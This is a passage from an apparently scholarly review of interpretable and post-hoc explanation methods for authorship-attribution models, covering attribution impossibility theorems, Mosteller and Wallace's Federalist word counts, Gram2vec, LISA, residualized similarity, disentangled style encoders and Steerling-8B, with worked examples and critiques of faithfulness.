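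One remedy is to train the model on the kind of altered inputs used in the test. In their 2024 paper on intrinsic and post-hoc explanation, Madsen and colleagues describe training models such as RoBERTa on partly masked texts, so that masking a word later is a fair test of its importance. Such tests would suit the LUAR-type models that Wang and colleagues trained on masked texts, but not their ordinary model. Another remedy is to make changes that keep the text natural, such as adding a few commas to a coffee review. This works even for a network trained without explanation in mind.

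The definition comes from researchers at Guide Labs, who have an interest in it because the company trains language models to be interpretable from the start, and a model trained on the altered inputs satisfies validity by design. They accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle but object that ordinary training does not guarantee it. Natural edits weaken this objection for changes to the text, but not for changes to hidden states, where it is hard to tell what counts as familiar.

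An explanation can meet both conditions and still be worded wrongly. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues give the example of an internal variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation may predict exactly what happens when someone changes the variable, but a reader who sees the label learns nothing about gender. The labels of SAE features have the same weakness, which can only be detected by testing the label separately from the number.

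### What importance scores cannot guarantee

Mathematical results limit what can be guaranteed about SHAP and similar tools. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods whose scores have two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output for a set of comparison inputs. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

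The theorem concerns people who want to infer from the scores how the output would respond if a feature changed. They might ask whether more commas would raise or lower a similarity score, or whether commas affect it at all. If the model could be any of a rich class of functions, which includes those that ordinary neural networks can represent, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. In symbols, every such rule satisfies

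$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case rate at which the rule correctly detects that the model behaves in a certain way, and specificity is the worst-case rate at which it correctly detects that the model doesn't. A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

A feature's importance score can't be used to predict which way the output will move when the feature changes. Suppose a model has only one feature, the rate of commas, and its output is 0.80 for this text and 0.60 on average for the comparison texts. The scores have to add up to the difference, so the importance of commas is 0.20. Two networks can both fit these figures and still respond differently to slightly more commas, with the output of one rising to 0.90 and that of the other falling to 0.70. An importance of zero is also compatible with a strong response to commas.

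The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how often they occur in practice. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on real tabular data and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. LIME and gradient-based methods could do better on simple tables, but did about as badly on images.

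The theorem has several exceptions. It does not apply to linear models, such as Setzu and colleagues' classifier based on letter sequences, where the exact effect of changing a feature can be calculated from its weight. Gradients are also reliable for small enough changes. The theorem assumes features that can take many values, such as comma frequency, so it does not directly cover explanations that treat each word as present or absent. Most importantly, it does not apply to changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this once the question is clear, because enough direct queries will answer it.

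Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties all at once. They checked the core of the proof with the proof checker Lean.

Training on Anna and Ben's reviews may produce a network that relies on topic in one run and an equally accurate network that relies on commas in another. A faithful ranking puts topic first for one network and commas first for the other. A stable ranking has to use the same order for both, so it is wrong about one of them unless it ranks the two features as tied. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and show that averaging the importance scores of 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable but produces such ties.

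Despite this result, one can still explain a single fixed network faithfully. A forensic laboratory that always uses the same release of LUAR therefore can't use the result to excuse a wrong explanation of the model's verdict. The result does undermine general claims such as "authorship models trained on these reviews rely on commas", and a laboratory that retrains its model can't assume that earlier explanations still hold.

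### How the authorship methods have fared

Few explanations of authorship models have been tested by changing the input or the model and observing the effect on the output. The table gives the results for the main methods and includes AI-text detection, treated as attribution with two candidates.

| Explanation | Does it predict the outputs? | Tested by changing hidden states? | Tested by changing the text? |
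|---|---|---|---|
| Setzu and colleagues' probes on medieval Latin | Not tested | No | No |
| Alshomary and colleagues' described clusters | Partly, but the descriptions play no part in the test | No | No |
| IXAM's descriptions of a chosen area | Not tested | No | No |
| Dugan and colleagues' SAE features, for the new classifier | Yes, exactly | Yes, passed by construction | Yes, partly passed |
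| The same features, for the original neural detector | Similar accuracy overall | No | No |
| "LUAR-type models rely mainly on style" | Not applicable | No | Yes, partly passed |

In the Latin corpus, it would be hard to tell from amnesic probing alone whether the model uses genre. Genre and author overlap so much that deleting genre would probably damage the attributions whether or not the model uses it, just as deleting "commas" would for Anna and Ben. A fairer test would use only Dante and Boccaccio, who appear in both genres, and would check with separate probes that the deletion left other signs of the author intact.

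No one has yet tested the cluster descriptions against the model's behaviour. If a text lies near a cluster described as using rhetorical questions, rewriting the text's questions as statements should move its vector away from that cluster, and further than an equally large edit to something else would. Until someone runs this test, the cluster descriptions and IXAM's descriptions are at best plausible. Kim and Jurgens's experiment tests whether a description fits a text, but not whether it explains a similarity score.

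Dugan and colleagues' rewriting test is the most demanding test applied to any of these explanations. The altered documents were natural enough to be reasonably valid, but agreement was only partial and the rewrites were not very selective.

Wang and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment tested a claim about a whole class of models. The paraphrased texts were ordinary prose, so this test was reasonably valid too, but selectivity is again the weak point, because paraphrasing changes topic words as well as style. Edits that change only one feature, such as adding commas or replacing the topic while keeping the grammar, would separate topic from style better. They would also work on a single pair of texts, which is what a court or a philologist needs, and they require only the network's similarity scores.

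## What do readable features explain, and what do they cost in accuracy?

A separate procedure produces the explanations of a neural network, so they need to be tested. When a system only adds up features a person can count, the sum is the explanation. Such systems are older than neural ones and usually less accurate.

### Counting function words

The best-known early example concerns the *Federalist* papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787–88 to win support for the US Constitution. The authorship of twelve essays was disputed between Hamilton and Madison, who wrote in very similar styles, with sentences averaging 34.55 and 34.59 words respectively. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, compared how often each man used particular words. They preferred function words, whose rates depend little on the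 subject. They considered "war" dangerous evidence because its rate rises in any essay about armies. The word that best distinguished the two men was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

One of their methods gives each essay a score:

$$y = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the rate of word $i$ per thousand words and $w_i$ is its weight. The weight is large when the two authors' rates are far apart and each author's rate is steady. A high score indicates that Hamilton is the more likely author. The weight of "there" is 0.0463, so two extra uses per thousand words add 0.09 to the score. Mosteller and Wallace also calculated how much each word contributes to the gap between an average Hamilton text and an average Madison one. By this measure, "upon" was about four times as important as any of the other 19 words they kept.

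Mosteller and Wallace set the word weights on half of the texts of known authorship and tested them on the other half, where Hamilton's texts scored 0.92 on average and Madison's −0.38, with no overlap. The words they had marked in advance as most likely to depend on the subject did badly on the second half. One group of these words separated Hamilton from Madison by 2.7 standard deviations on the first half but only 0.9 on the second, while the separation for "upon" rose from 3.3 to 3.8. Eleven of the twelve disputed essays scored on Madison's side, and the other, number 55, fell near the middle. A more thorough analysis using Bayes' theorem attributed all twelve to Madison.

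Authorship studies still use function words, though *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) notes that no authoritative list of them exists. Many studies just take the 100 or 200 most frequent words.

### How Gram2vec describes a text

Gram2vec extends this approach to grammar. It measures 680 features in nine groups (Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, 2024, *Gram2Vec*). The largest group is 324 pairs of adjacent parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun. The other groups are 145 function words, 63 letters, 46 word-form tags (such as past tense), 45 grammatical relations, 19 punctuation marks, 18 parts of speech, 10 emojis and 10 constructions, including passive clauses and tag questions.

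An automatic parser first labels each word's part of speech and grammatical role. Gram2vec then counts each feature and divides by the total for its group, so the value for commas is their share of all punctuation marks. It then subtracts the feature's average in a background collection and divides by the standard deviation there. A result of 2 means the text's value is two standard deviations above the average.

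In short texts, these values can depend on very few examples. One author's text messages scored 6.72 for a coordinating conjunction followed directly by a subordinating one, based on two examples. In one, "But with all the fitting rooms closed", the parser treated "with" as a subordinating conjunction, though it would be a preposition in many grammars. The feature is traceable because anyone who runs the same parser will get the same value, but a reader counting by hand might get a different one.

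### Splitting a score into contributions

To compare two texts, one takes the cosine similarity of their standardised vectors. It is a sum with one term per feature:

$$\cos(a,b) = \sum_i c_i, \qquad c_i = \frac{a_i \, b_i}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The term $c_i$ is the exact contribution of feature $i$. It is positive if both texts lie on the same side of the average, negative if they lie on opposite sides, and zero if either text is exactly average.

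Suppose Gram2vec had only three features. In text A, 8 of the 40 punctuation marks are commas, 8 of the 200 function words are "but", and 3 of the 10 constructions are passive clauses. In text B, the counts are 6 of 30, 6 of 150 and 1 of 10.

| Feature | Share in A | Share in B | Background average | Standard deviation | A, standardised | B, standardised | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
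| Commas | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −2 | −2 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| "But" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Passive clauses | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | −1 | −1/9 = −0.11 |

Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its entries add up to 9, so each product is divided by 3 × 3 = 9. The similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. The shared low use of commas and the shared high use of "but" each add 0.44, and the difference in passive clauses subtracts 0.11.

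Unlike the positions in a LUAR vector, each line of the table refers to something a reader can find in the two texts.

### Faithful to the arithmetic

Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat intrinsic explanations as fully faithful because such explanations show exactly how the system works. This is true of the table above, because it contains the whole calculation from the counts to the score. It is not guaranteed for attention weights, which the paper also classes as intrinsic, because they are only part of the calculation.

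Even a complete list of contributions does not directly predict what an edit would do. Suppose someone adds commas to text B until it reaches the background average. The contribution of commas falls from 0.44 to zero, but the similarity falls by only 0.33, to 0.45, because the edit also shortens B's vector, which makes the remaining features count for more. In the real program, new commas would also change the frequencies of part-of-speech pairs that include punctuation. With a readable system, though, one can recalculate the score for the edited text and see exactly which terms changed.

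The contributions also depend on the background collection. If passive clauses made up 40% of constructions there instead of 20%, both texts would fall below the average, and the same counts (3 of 10 and 1 of 10) would raise the similarity instead of lowering it. A forensic report that lists contributions therefore needs to state which texts the averages come from and why those texts are a fair comparison.

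Most importantly, the table explains why the score is 0.78, not whether the same person wrote both texts. Two strangers who both avoid commas would get the same 0.44. Whether 0.78 is good evidence of a common author depends on how often pairs of texts by different people score that high, which only tests on texts of known authorship can establish.

### A thousand letter sequences

The Latin pair classifier that Setzu and colleagues trained uses such a sum with many terms. It takes the frequencies of two- and three-character sequences, gives more weight to sequences found in fewer texts, and keeps the 1,000 that best distinguish the labels. It then computes a weighted sum of the differences between two passages on these features and adds a constant of 2.29. A total above zero means "same author".

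The next largest weight after the −4.8 on "ae" is −3.98, on "ae" at the end of a word, so both reflect the same spelling habit. The weights show that the classifier relies on this habit, but not that the habit was the author's. The spelling in a printed edition may come from a scribe or a modern editor, in which case the explanation would be faithful to the classifier but poor evidence of who wrote the text.

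Setzu and colleagues checked the ranking by setting the weights to zero one at a time, starting with the largest in absolute value, without retraining. After very few removals, the classifier did no better than one that ignores its input. When they removed sequences in random order, performance fell much more slowly. This confirms that the classifier's verdicts depend mainly on the top weights, but the other sequences may still contain useful information about authorship. The largest weights are all negative, and the largest positive one is only 0.19. Without the negative weights, little offsets the constant of 2.29, so the classifier probably answered "same author" for every pair. Retraining on the remaining sequences might restore much of its accuracy.

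Some of the weights faithfully reflect how the classifier decides but make no sense to a reader. The largest positive weight belongs to "gab", so a bigger difference in the use of "gab" pushes the verdict towards "same author". No philologist would accept this as a reason. Setzu and colleagues also find it counter-intuitive, and speculate that such sequences act together as a kind of threshold.

Shortening the list can make the explanation misleading. When Setzu and colleagues showed only the ten most extreme weights, the contributions seemed to contradict the verdicts. Including the other 990 terms removes the contradiction, but few readers could take in all 1,000.

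The same difficulty affects Gram2vec. In a case study, Zeng and colleagues show five of its features for each pair of texts. For a pair by different authors, they pick the features whose values differ most. The top one is the word "further", at −0.1 in one text and 5.3 in the other. The product of these values is only −0.5, so the feature at the head of the list took almost nothing off the sum. (It did lower the score indirectly, by lengthening one of the vectors.)

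For a pair by the same author, the chosen features are ones that are unusual in both texts in the same way. For the five chosen here, the products of the two texts' values add up to about 42. The squared length of a standardised vector with 680 features averages about 680, so these five probably contribute roughly 0.06 to the pair's similarity of 0.20. Two of the five, passive clauses and the subjects of passive clauses, measure the same habit.

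A short list of features would be safer if it ranked them by contribution, merged those that measure the same thing, and gave the total contribution of the features left out. Readers could then see whether the listed features determine the verdict.

### How much accuracy is lost?

Zeng and colleagues compared Gram2vec with neural models on 10,000 pairs of texts per corpus. In half of the pairs, one author wrote both texts. The table gives AUCs. The sentence encoder is all-mpnet-base-v2, a general model trained to represent meaning.

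| Texts | Gram2vec | LUAR | Wegmann and colleagues' topic-controlled model | Sentence encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

LUAR led Gram2vec by about 20 points on all three English corpora. The gap was smaller on comments from a Russian website, where Gram2vec scored 0.65 and a Russian version of LUAR scored 0.74. In the earlier test by Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow, which mixed several genres, Gram2vec's equal error rate was 27.6% and LUAR's was 15.5%.

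These figures probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by using readable features. The neural models were trained on 50,000 pairs from each corpus, while the cosine score gives every Gram2vec feature the same weight, whether or not it helps to tell authors apart. Learning the weights could raise accuracy and still leave each feature's contribution exact. Adding more features without learning weights helped little. When Zeng and colleagues combined Gram2vec with ELFEN, a program that also measures things like vocabulary richness and readability, the two together scored 0.63 on Reddit, 0.74 on Amazon reviews and 0.70 on fan fiction.

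Topic accounts for another part of the gap, at least on fan fiction. More than half of the authors in the training collection contributed only one story, and Zeng and colleagues divided the stories into paragraphs, so many same-author pairs are probably two passages from one story, with the same characters. On fan fiction, the sentence encoder does as well as LUAR, while the topic-controlled model is only three points ahead of Gram2vec. A system that ignores names and subjects is less accurate on such pairs, but this doesn't matter in a case where topic is not sound evidence.

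The results differ on Reddit comments, where the sentence encoder barely beats Gram2vec and the topic-controlled model beats both by more than ten points. The authorship models seem to detect habits of style in those comments that Gram2vec's features miss or that an unweighted sum obscures. LUAR also had an advantage because it was originally trained on Reddit.

### When counting keeps up

Using readable features does not always reduce accuracy. Setzu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on letter sequences to choose among five medieval Latin authors, and its accuracy was 0.989, against 0.978 for RoBERTa. The test set had about 273 passages, so the difference amounts to three of them. RoBERTa was also at a disadvantage, because it can read only 512 tokens at a time and Setzu and colleagues cut off the rest of longer passages. It is therefore fair to treat the two systems as about equally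 accurate on this task.

On the same corpus, the linear classifier scored well below RoBERTa when deciding whether two passages shared an author (0.836 against 0.957). This may be because the linear classifier receives only the size of each difference between the passages, while RoBERTa reads both passages in full. Since all the pairs come from the same five authors, RoBERTa could learn to recognise each author and then compare.

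The *Federalist* papers provide another exception. Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on the 65 essays known to be by Hamilton or Madison, leaving out one essay at a time and predicting its author. They measured the squared error of the predicted probabilities, where lower is better. With a linear classifier, counts of 145 words from Mosteller and Wallace's study scored 0.049. The best language-model embeddings, from RoBERTa, scored 0.120. Embeddings from GPT-4 and two Llama models scored between 0.17 and 0.18, no better than ignoring the text and always using Madison's share of the essays as the probability that he wrote the one left out.

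The comparison favours the 145 words, because Mosteller and Wallace chose many of them for how well they separated Hamilton from Madison. With the essays' full vocabulary, plain counts had an error of 0.113, hardly better than RoBERTa. But compressing those counts into ten numbers with a standard linear method reduced the error to 0.022, so the advantage of word counts does not depend entirely on the hand-picked list. None of the networks was an authorship model like LUAR, and 65 essays are very few for training a classifier on thousands of unlabelled dimensions.

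Both exceptions involve a short list of candidates and plenty of text by each, as do many historical disputes. Counting loses the most accuracy when an investigator is comparing two short anonymous comments.

### Features written by a language model

Counts cannot capture some aspects of style, such as sarcasm and politeness. To obtain such features, Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, used GPT-3 to describe the style of 10,000 Reddit posts in response to 93 prompts, and then to break its descriptions into short statements such as "The author is using an emoji". They trained a smaller network on the results to estimate the probability that a given statement fits a given text. Their system, LISA, represents each text by its probabilities for 768 selected statements. The LISA styles in Alshomary and colleagues' comparison come from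 this work.

LISA's best version scored higher than LUAR and the topic-controlled model on a benchmark for matching sentences by style, such as formality or the use of contractions. It averaged 0.79, compared with 0.75 for LUAR and 0.74 for the topic-controlled model. This version applies one learned weight to each statement, so the squared distance between two texts splits exactly into 768 terms, just as a Gram2vec score splits into contributions.

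The probabilities themselves can be wrong. In one example from the paper, LISA gave a gamer's cheer in capital letters a probability of 1.00 for "The author uses two exclamation marks", although it contains none, apparently because the tone is excited. When Patel and colleagues checked 2,000 high-scoring statements, about 10% were plainly wrong and another 6% rested on spurious associations like this one. The smaller network's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.34 with human judgements. Agreement was good for the sentiment of Yelp reviews (0.79) and close to zero for incorrect grammar (0.08 or less).

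A LISA explanation is therefore faithful from the probabilities onwards, but the probabilities themselves come from a neural network that nobody can read. Zeng and colleagues do not count such features as traceable, because the language model's output does not reveal why it assigned a feature to a text. Readers can check a Gram2vec value by running the parser and looking at the words it counted. They can also reread a text to judge whether LISA's 0.97 for politeness seems right, but they can recompute that number only by running the same network again.

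Some of LISA's statements could become traceable, since a one-line program can count exclamation marks and would never report any that aren't there. No such program exists for politeness or nostalgia, where a language model has the most to add.

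## Can a system keep readable features and match neural accuracy?

Gram2vec is less accurate than LUAR, but a reader can check every part of its scores. Researchers have tried to build systems that are both accurate and readable. They have added a neural correction to a readable score, trained a network to write out reasons for its judgements, and built language models that add up the contributions of named concepts. Each of these designs leaves a different part of the decision unreadable.

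### A readable score with a neural correction

Zeng and colleagues call their method residualized similarity. It begins with the cosine similarity $s$ of two texts' Gram2vec vectors. The correct answer $y$ is 1 if one author wrote both texts and −1 if not, so the error in the readable score, called the residual, is

$$r = y - s$$

A neural network learns to predict this error. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted residual $\hat{r}$ and the true one, over about 50,000 pairs of texts. To judge a new pair, the system computes

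$$\text{score} = s + \hat{r}$$

and answers "same author" if the score exceeds a threshold. If $s$ is 0.20, for example, the ideal correction is 0.80 when one person wrote both texts and −1.20 when two people did. (The network's output always lies between −1 and 1, so it can't reach −1.20.)

The network receives the Gram2vec and LUAR vectors of both texts, and an attention layer learns how to weigh the four vectors. The table gives AUCs. The Pikabu comments are in Russian.

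| Texts | Gram2vec alone | Gram2vec plus correction | LUAR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Pikabu | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The correction closes most of the gap on the English texts and all of it on Pikabu. Zeng and colleagues also tried six other networks in place of LUAR, and saw no clear pattern in whether the combined system or the network alone did better. But the combined system scored lower in 17 of the 22 comparisons, higher in four and the same in one. It never lost more than five points, so keeping the readable score usually lowers performance only slightly.

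The corrected system's accuracy seems to depend little on the readable features. When Zeng and colleagues replaced Gram2vec with ELFEN, which also measures vocabulary and readability, the readable system's score on Reddit fell to 0.59, but the corrected score stayed at 0.80. They count this as a success because the method can improve different readable systems. It also suggests that the network can account for most of the accuracy, whichever readable system it corrects.

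The training target helps to explain this, because if the network predicted every residual perfectly, the sum would be $s + (y - s) = y$, and $s$ would cancel out. For example, if an editor added commas to a text and lowered its readable score by 0.33, the author would be the same, so a perfect correction would rise by 0.33 and the final score would not change. Real corrections are imperfect, so the readable score still affects the final score, but its effect shrinks as the network's predictions improve.

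The correction's benefit also depends on the kind of text used to train it. A correction trained on Reddit raised the AUC on fan fiction only from 0.69 to 0.71, while one trained on fan fiction raised it to 0.87. On Pikabu, the correction trained on English Reddit comments lowered the AUC from 0.65 to 0.62. A forensic analyst with an unusual kind of document may therefore gain little over using Gram2vec alone.

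### How much of the verdict is readable?

For each pair of texts, Zeng and colleagues calculate an "interpretability confidence", meant to measure how much of the result comes from the readable features. If the verdict is "same author", it is

$$C = \frac{1+s}{1+s+|\hat{r}|}$$

and if the verdict is "different authors", it is

$$C = \frac{1-s}{1-s+|\hat{r}|}$$

The lowest possible similarity is −1, so Gram2vec's contribution to a "same author" verdict is measured as the distance from −1 up to $s$. Its contribution to a "different authors" verdict is the distance from 1 down to $s$. With no correction, $C$ is 1. On Reddit, $C$ averaged 0.65, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that the system keeps a useful amount of interpretability.

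The worked examples are two pairs of fan fiction passages, with a threshold of 0.5. The first pair is by different authors, with one passage about a Jedi duel and the other about a clan of animals fighting rats. The second pair is by a single author, and both passages are about a haunted mirror.

| Pair | Gram2vec | Correction | Final score | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi and rats | 0.09 | +0.29 | 0.38 | Different authors | 0.91/1.20 = 0.76 |
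| Haunted mirror | 0.20 | +0.82 | 1.02 | Same author | 1.20/2.02 = 0.59 |

Both verdicts are right, but the confidence figures are misleading. For the Jedi and rats, the true residual was −1.09, so a good correction would have been strongly negative. The network predicted +0.29, which pushed the score towards the wrong answer, and the readable features produced the correct verdict in spite of it. The network supplied none of the support for that verdict, but a reader who sees 0.76 would naturally assume it supplied the remaining 24%. A correction of −0.29, which would have supported the verdict, gives the same 0.76 because the formula ignores the sign.

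For the mirror passages, Gram2vec alone scores 0.30 below the threshold, which would give the opposite verdict. The network's correction of 0.82 raises the score to 0.52 above the threshold. Measured from the threshold, all the support for "same author" comes from the network, yet the readable features receive 0.59 of the credit.

This happens because the formula measures the score from −1, although two texts with unrelated grammar will score near 0. A score of 0 is no evidence of anything, but the formula counts it as a contribution of 1. Since the correction is at most 1 in size, a Gram2vec score of 0 always gives a confidence of at least 0.5.

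If Gram2vec were replaced with a program that returns 0 for every pair, the network would decide everything, but the confidence would still never fall below 0.5, and it would be 0.65 whenever the correction was about 0.54 in size. So the average confidence of 0.65 on Reddit is not good evidence that the readable features mostly determine the system's decisions there.

Zeng and colleagues reply to part of this by arguing that the features the texts share contribute to the final score even when the correction reverses the verdict. This is true of the mirror passages, where the frequent passive clauses and missing commas helped to make $s$ positive. The reversal also depends on the threshold of 0.5, a round figure that Zeng and colleagues chose for the illustration. With 680 features, 0.20 may be quite a high similarity, and the pair might have passed a threshold tuned for Gram2vec. Printing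 the readable score, the signed correction and a tuned threshold for each, without the percentage, would be clearer.

The basis for the 0.82 is unknown. Both mirror passages name characters from the video game series *Kingdom Hearts* and involve someone trapped behind glass, so they probably come from the same story. The network may have matched the plot and the names. If so, the passive clauses had little to do with the verdict, even though both texts contain them. A reader also can't work out how an edit would change the correction, because the network takes the Gram2vec vectors as input too. Changing a comma changes both terms of the sum, and a reader can recalculate only the readable one by hand.

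Zeng and colleagues say their system identifies measurable features that it actually used and quantifies how far these account for the result. They don't claim to have built a complete explainable system, but the size of the unexplained part is known for every pair. I would not trust the percentage, but the raw correction is useful. Neither LUAR nor the descriptions of its clusters include an equivalent figure.

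### Separate vectors for style and content

If a system needs a neural part, researchers can try to keep topic out of it and train it to generate explanations for its decisions. Man, Pham and colleagues (2026) try both in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*.

Training has two stages. In the first, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters is trained contrastively on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. For each document, a keyword search finds documents by other people that share many of its words, so the model can't identify the author from shared vocabulary alone. In the second stage, this model becomes the style encoder, and a general-purpose text encoder becomes the content encoder. Each encoder converts a text into a separate vector.

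A third network, the generator, has two jobs. It has to rebuild a text from its style vector and content vector together. It also has to compare texts. Given two style vectors, it writes whether one author produced both texts and why, and given two content vectors, it does the same for their subject matter. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{rebuild}} + 0.1\,(K_{\text{style}} + K_{\text{content}}) + 0.5\,L_{\text{compare}}$$

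As is usual in a variational autoencoder, the two $K$ terms limit how much information each vector can carry. For the comparisons, Man and colleagues picked 132,000 hard pairs, in which one author writes about different topics or different authors write about similar ones.

To attribute a text, the system ranks candidates by the cosine similarity of their style vectors to the text's. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks. HRS covers five kinds of online text, including board-game reviews and science questions.

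| Texts | LUAR | First stage only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.934 | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| PAN21 benchmark | 0.601 | 0.579 | 0.610 |
| HRS, average | 0.292 | 0.412 | 0.473 |

The first stage, which used a larger network and more varied texts, produced two thirds of the lead over LUAR on HRS, and separating style from content added the rest. Writing reasons also seems to help a little, since the average on HRS was 0.455 when a simple classifier made the comparison without them.

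The system's stated reasons may not be faithful, even if its attribution improves. The system ranks authors by cosine similarity, but the generator explains a separate judgement of its own, which could disagree with the ranking. The generator also learned to give reasons from examples in which another language model, QwQ-32B, justified answers already known to be correct. Those examples teach it what a good justification looks like, but not what affected the similarity score. The prompt for comparing styles asks for the verdict before the reasons, so the reasons can't have influenced even the generator's own verdict.

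The published example compares two recipe reviews by one person. The explanation cites their informal tone, the phrase "make this again" and a closing note that begins "Made for". Both reviews have these features, although the closing notes appear to refer to events on the recipe site, and other members may well write them too. But the explanation also cites spices for chicken and beans in one review and lemon juice in the other.

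Those ingredients are content, but the prompt for this task contains only style vectors. If the generator got the ingredients from the vectors, style and content are not fully separated. It could also have reproduced them from its training texts, which include recipe reviews. The design doesn't rule out a leak through the vectors, because the training formula treats the two vectors as independent given the text, but both can still contain the topic.

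Man and colleagues report no test of faithfulness. They concede that the explanations depend on the underlying language model and may not match human intuition, but that concerns plausibility, not faithfulness. Faithfulness could be tested by deleting the "Made for" notes and measuring whether the cosine similarity falls.

### Language models built on named concepts

Another option is to put the names into the computation itself. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs did this in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that they presented in August 2026. An ordinary language model scores each possible word $y$ by multiplying its last hidden state $h$ by that word's weights $W_y$. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

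$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of directions that the model learned without names, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The last step is linear, so the word's score splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose the word "espresso" scores 6.3. A named concept for coffee might contribute 2.0 and one for informal tone 0.5, while unnamed directions contribute 3.0 and the remainder 0.8.

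At each word, the model uses at most 32 of its 33,732 named concepts and at most 128 of its 101,196 unnamed ones. To get the names, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags, and had a language model label each group. They then trained another model to mark these concepts throughout the training text.

The split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues stress, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. The three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concept directions were random, so exactness alone proves little. Training makes the split meaningful by penalising wrong concepts and randomly dropping part of the remainder, so that the model can't rely on the remainder too heavily.

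Madsen and colleagues take the absolute size of each part's contribution and calculate the share that comes from concepts, named or not. The share was 0.88 before instruction tuning (training the model to follow requests) and 0.89 after. In the espresso example, it would be 5.5/6.3, or 0.87, but the named concepts would account for only 2.5/6.3, or 0.40. The share can therefore be high even when named concepts account for less than half of the prediction, and the unnamed concepts need labels after training, as SAE features do.

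People judged the machine-written concept labels to be a fairly good fit. After seeing the words most associated with a concept, they rated its machine-written label 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for labels written by other people. However, this covered only 34 concepts, and in an earlier round people found a recognisable concept in the words just 55% of the time.

Adding a concept's direction to the hidden states, which should make the model write about that concept, gave more mixed results. After the main training run, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strong the intervention. Further training, which included such interventions, raised the average score for expressing the concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. A named direction in the last step evidently doesn't guarantee that the earlier layers respond to it.

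### What the named concepts cost

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. It scored higher than two of them and lower than the other four. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged between 27.9% and 55.4%. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these gaps don't measure how much the concepts reduce accuracy.

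Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models on the same data with and without the concepts. They conclude that the concepts reduce performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. This is plausible, but the largest training budget in that comparison was about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

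Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing it altogether raised the concepts' share to 100% by definition, but cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, from about 36% to 31%.

Steerling-8B predicts words rather than authors, and its concepts would be poorly suited to authorship attribution because about 33,600 of the named ones describe content and only about 80 describe tone. An authorship model of this type would need concepts for writing habits, such as avoiding commas. Its similarity scores would also be harder to interpret, because multiplying two vectors with three parts each gives nine terms, some of which would mix named concepts with unnamed ones.

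### Which part of the decision can a person read?

| System | Readable | Unreadable | Size of the unreadable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram2vec alone | The counts and the whole sum | Nothing after the parser | None |
| Zeng and colleagues' corrected score | The counts and their similarity | The correction, which can reverse the verdict | Known for each pair |
| Man and colleagues' autoencoder | Reasons written alongside the verdict | The vectors and the similarity that ranks authors | Unknown |
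| Steerling-8B | Named concepts' contributions to each word | How the network detects concepts, the unnamed directions and the remainder | Known for the last step only |

For a court, it matters where the readable part of a system begins. The corrected score is readable from the text onward, so an opposing expert can recount features such as commas. Steerling-8B becomes readable only just before the output. A reader could learn that "informal tone" added 0.5 to a word's score, but not which features of the text led the network to detect that tone. The autoencoder's reasons may point to real phrases, but the ranking does not use those reasons.

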